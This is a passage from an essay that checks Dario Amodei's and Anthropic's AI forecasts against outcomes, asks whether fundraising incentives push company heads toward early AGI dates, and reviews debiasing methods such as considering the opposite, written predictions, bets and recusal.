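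### What happened to Amodei's forecasts

Amodei is a good person to start with because, as far as Redwood Research knew in late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for AGI.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Too early, even for Anthropic's own code |
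| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Unclear, because statements from Anthropic conflict |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" exists | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness are "relics of the past" | November 2036 | Open |

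The forecasts about code are the only ones whose deadlines have passed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the first of them in October 2025. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. Some teams had reached 90%, and the company's average would be closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts.

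The forecast looks much worse if Amodei meant everybody's code. That autumn, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys to estimate that AI wrote only 20–25% of production code. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the two verdicts show why a critic should decide what a forecast meant before grading it.

Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. According to a French-language press report, Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus says only that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If these figures measure roughly the same thing as Redwood Research's, Anthropic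 passed 90% between 7 and 18 months after the forecast, rather than within the predicted three to six.

This error is in the direction the critic predicted, but one miss is weak evidence. Redwood Research interprets Amodei as giving himself about a 65% chance of being right within six months, which left about a 35% chance of a miss. Someone certain of a miss would have given it only about 2.9 times (1 / 0.35) the probability Amodei did. The article's author, who expected a miss but wasn't certain, puts the ratio at a little over 2.

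Amodei later said in an interview with the businessman Marc Benioff that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Many journalists reported only the first answer. Redwood Research concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks, especially when he has an incentive to mislead. It still trusts precise claims in Anthropic's official documents, because the company has more ways of preventing falsehoods there. The gap between Cherny's remark and the prospectus fits this advice.

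A reader can accept this evidence without an opinion on when AGI will arrive, as the third step requires. But it shows only that Amodei overstated how well a forecast had turned out, not that he made the forecast because Anthropic needed money.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is still unresolved. The company told the White House's science office that it expected systems at least as capable as Nobel laureates in most disciplines. Redwood Research put the chance of this happening by early 2027 at about 6%. It proposed counting the forecast as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other research that people can do remotely, or most remote white-collar work.

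The evidence since then has been mixed. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but the same post calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

The sceptical forecast may also have been too slow. Redwood Research expected AI to make research engineers perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, which would speed up AI development as a whole by less than that. METR found that development at Anthropic as a whole has already roughly doubled in speed, a finding also covered in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But Redwood Research calculated that Anthropic's date would probably require AI to make engineers about five times as fast by September 2026,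 and to do virtually all research engineering by December. The doubling METR found doesn't suggest that Anthropic is that far along.

### People who don't need investors

If forecasters give early dates because they need investment, people without that need should give later dates, and some do. Redwood Research's article on Anthropic's code put the full automation of research engineering at around the start of 2032, five years after Anthropic expected AI more capable than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their date for AGI.

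But Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and has no AI company to raise money for, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. His forecast could have causes other than a need for investors. Perhaps he learned something at OpenAI that outsiders don't know, or perhaps people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to work there.

Demis Hassabis is another comparison, because he heads Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes a lot of money from advertising. He has spoken of finding cures for all diseases within the next decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. This is about as ambitious as Amodei's forecast about cancer and Alzheimer's, so a need for investors can't be the only reason for such a forecast. The comparison isn't perfect, because Yeni Şafak reports that Google is also seeking new funding for its data centres.

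Amodei made his forecast about diseases in a video for investors, which allows a test of another prediction, that he gives investors earlier dates than he gives the public. He doesn't seem to do this for diseases. He told investors "less than a decade", and his essays give the public much the same figure, 5 to 10 years.

A critic would also want to know what Amodei expected before he co-founded Anthropic. He was already warning about the dangers of AI by then, but all the forecasts in the table came later, so they can't show whether founding the company changed the dates he predicted.

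### Statements that should have been bad for business

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX listed its own risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

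These warnings appear to go against the company's interest, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks. Mowshowitz even thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

The warnings also don't address the accusation, which is about dates rather than danger. Anthropic told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, but a company head who wanted people to believe in early dates could say this too. It would be stronger evidence if someone raising money said that AGI was further away than investors thought.

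Anthropic's contracts are better evidence of what its leaders believe. Most of its cloud computing agreements are noncancelable, so it will owe the money even if AI progress is slow. Leaders who privately expected slow progress would have been reckless to sign them. The contracts are therefore evidence against deliberate misreporting, though ordinary growth in demand might also justify them. They don't rule out wishful thinking, and they give Anthropic a stronger reason to keep investors enthusiastic.

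### Corrections, and the critics' own standards

Public deadlines may discourage Amodei from exaggerating. A blogger at Daring Fireball put the forecast about code on his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. But the risk of embarrassment didn't stop Amodei from calling the forecast "absolutely true". The prospectus has a stronger safeguard, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

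The seventh step applies to Amodei as well as to his critics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some people who warned about AI used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Ten months later he told investors that AI could bring "an age of miracles". Anyone who distrusts other people's forecasts because of their religious language has the same reason to distrust his.

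Another reader of Alexander's essay proposed that people test themselves by noticing how they react to minor scandals that have nothing to do with ideology. Someone who always excuses his own side and condemns the other shouldn't trust his judgment on larger disputes either. Similarly, a critic who calls Amodei dishonest for missing a deadline by up to a year could ask what he himself said the last time a sceptic was wrong by that much.

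### How much should a reader adjust?

The forecast about code gives a rough idea of how far off Amodei was. The middle of his range was 4.5 months, and the true figure was between 7 and 18 months, or about 1.6 to 4 times as long. Anthropic's date for powerful AI, around January 2027, was about 22 months away when the company announced it. Multiplying 22 months by 1.6 and by 4 moves the date to between early 2028 and mid-2032.

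A reader with no evidence except Amodei's forecast could use this range instead of his date. But the range depends on a single forecast about a much easier problem and, like any correction based on a track record, it would be the same whatever had caused his error. By December 2026, readers also have newer evidence, including METR's report, which should matter more than a corrected forecast from 2025.

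The evidence therefore supports only part of the accusation. Amodei's clearest short-range forecast was too early, and he later exaggerated its success, but nothing links the error to Anthropic's need for money. His record also can't show how company heads behave in general, which would require collecting the dated forecasts of Altman, Hassabis and others, including those that came true.

The coming year could provide a better test. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, and Altman called going public "ill-advised". If needing new investors leads executives to predict earlier dates, Amodei's dates should now move later relative to Altman's. The test will be less informative if Anthropic's computing bills soon force it to raise more money.

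### Does it help to know about one's own biases?

Alexander thinks bias arguments are most valuable when people apply them to themselves. The evidence that people can do this by learning about a bias and watching out for it is poor. *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (Kenyon and Beaulac, 2014) describes Baruch Fischhoff's work on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had expected it. Explaining the bias to people and asking them to avoid it didn't help much, nor did making them care more about accuracy or having them look for the bias in others first.

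Self-examination can make the problem worse. Someone who asks herself whether she is being fair will use the same biased judgment to answer, and may then hold her opinion more firmly because she believes she has checked it. To correct a bias, she would have to notice it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough mental control to do so. The laboratory head may suspect that money affects her forecast, but she can't tell by introspection whether it has moved the forecast by one year or ten.

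*Giving Debiasing Away*, by Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield, reports more mixed results for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's views. Short lessons about the bias helped in some studies but not in others, and one researcher called such teaching "absolutely worthless" by itself. Critical thinking also seldom carries over from one subject to another. Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel prizes but believed vitamin C could treat cancer despite overwhelming evidence against it.

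### Considering the opposite

The most effective method Kenyon and Beaulac found is to imagine other outcomes and work out what would have to happen to produce them. The laboratory head could suppose that it is 2040 and AGI still doesn't exist, and the professor could suppose that it arrived in 2029. Each would then write down the most likely reasons.

This is hard to do alone. In the experiments, researchers usually guided people through the exercise. Without help, people may be unwilling or unable to think of plausible alternatives, and those who try may not be disciplined enough to improve their judgment. Waiting before deciding may also help. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a study in which delay reduced confirmation bias among clinicians making diagnoses, but they didn't know whether delay would help outside the clinic.

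Two readers of Alexander's essay had tried a stricter exercise, a debate in which each person may cite only sources from the other side. One found it incredibly useful. The other said it soon became boring, because both debaters avoided citing anything and waited for the other to make a mistake.

### Working with an opponent

An opponent can supply alternatives that a forecaster fails to imagine. Results so far suggest that opponents are better at finding particular errors than at changing each other's general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's debaters hardly changed their estimates in two months. But after titotal and another critic examined the *AI 2027* model, the team made corrections that moved one of Eli Lifland's central estimates by more than two years. The laboratory head might therefore learn more by asking a sceptic to check her spreadsheet than by debating the future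 of AI with him.

### Written predictions

A written prediction prevents a forecaster from misremembering what she expected, even if she is as prone to hindsight bias as everyone else. It can also help her critics. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits a forecast by Amodei on a date the critic had marked on his calendar. He had expected to find the forecast laughable, but decided that Amodei had been wrong mainly because he had put the point too simply.

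Amodei's forecast also shows that a recorded prediction can be hard to judge, because people still disagree about whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's, and whether throwaway scripts count. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to make predictions for the next 3 to 12 months with clear rules for judging them. But the article's author worries that public grading gives companies a reason not to make predictions, and promises to praise company heads who make meaningful short-term ones.

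### Bets

A bet makes people say how sure they are. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, said there was no "chance in hell" that Anthropic would meet its financial projections. Mowshowitz replied that he would bet against anyone who offered odds that matched that certainty.

Bets about AGI are harder to arrange. Under a forum post about the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. They accepted that the bet wouldn't suit people who are certain that doom or utopia will soon follow AGI, since winning money would do them little good. The sceptic could instead pay first and collect a larger sum later if AGI hasn't arrived, but this amounts to a loan to the other bettor, who may get better terms from a bank.

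A willingness to bet is good evidence that a forecaster is sincere, but weaker evidence that she has judged the question well. In Fischhoff's work, making people care about accuracy did little to reduce hindsight bias, and betting may do no more to reduce wishful thinking.

### Recusal

Judges who have a stake in a case are expected to leave it to someone else, and forecasters could do the same. The laboratory head then wouldn't have to detect her own bias or estimate its size. But she knows things that outsiders don't, and a forecast made without that knowledge could be worse than a biased one. She could give her test results, including the disappointing ones, to people with no shares in the company and let them forecast the date. They would still depend on her to share everything, as METR depended on Anthropic.
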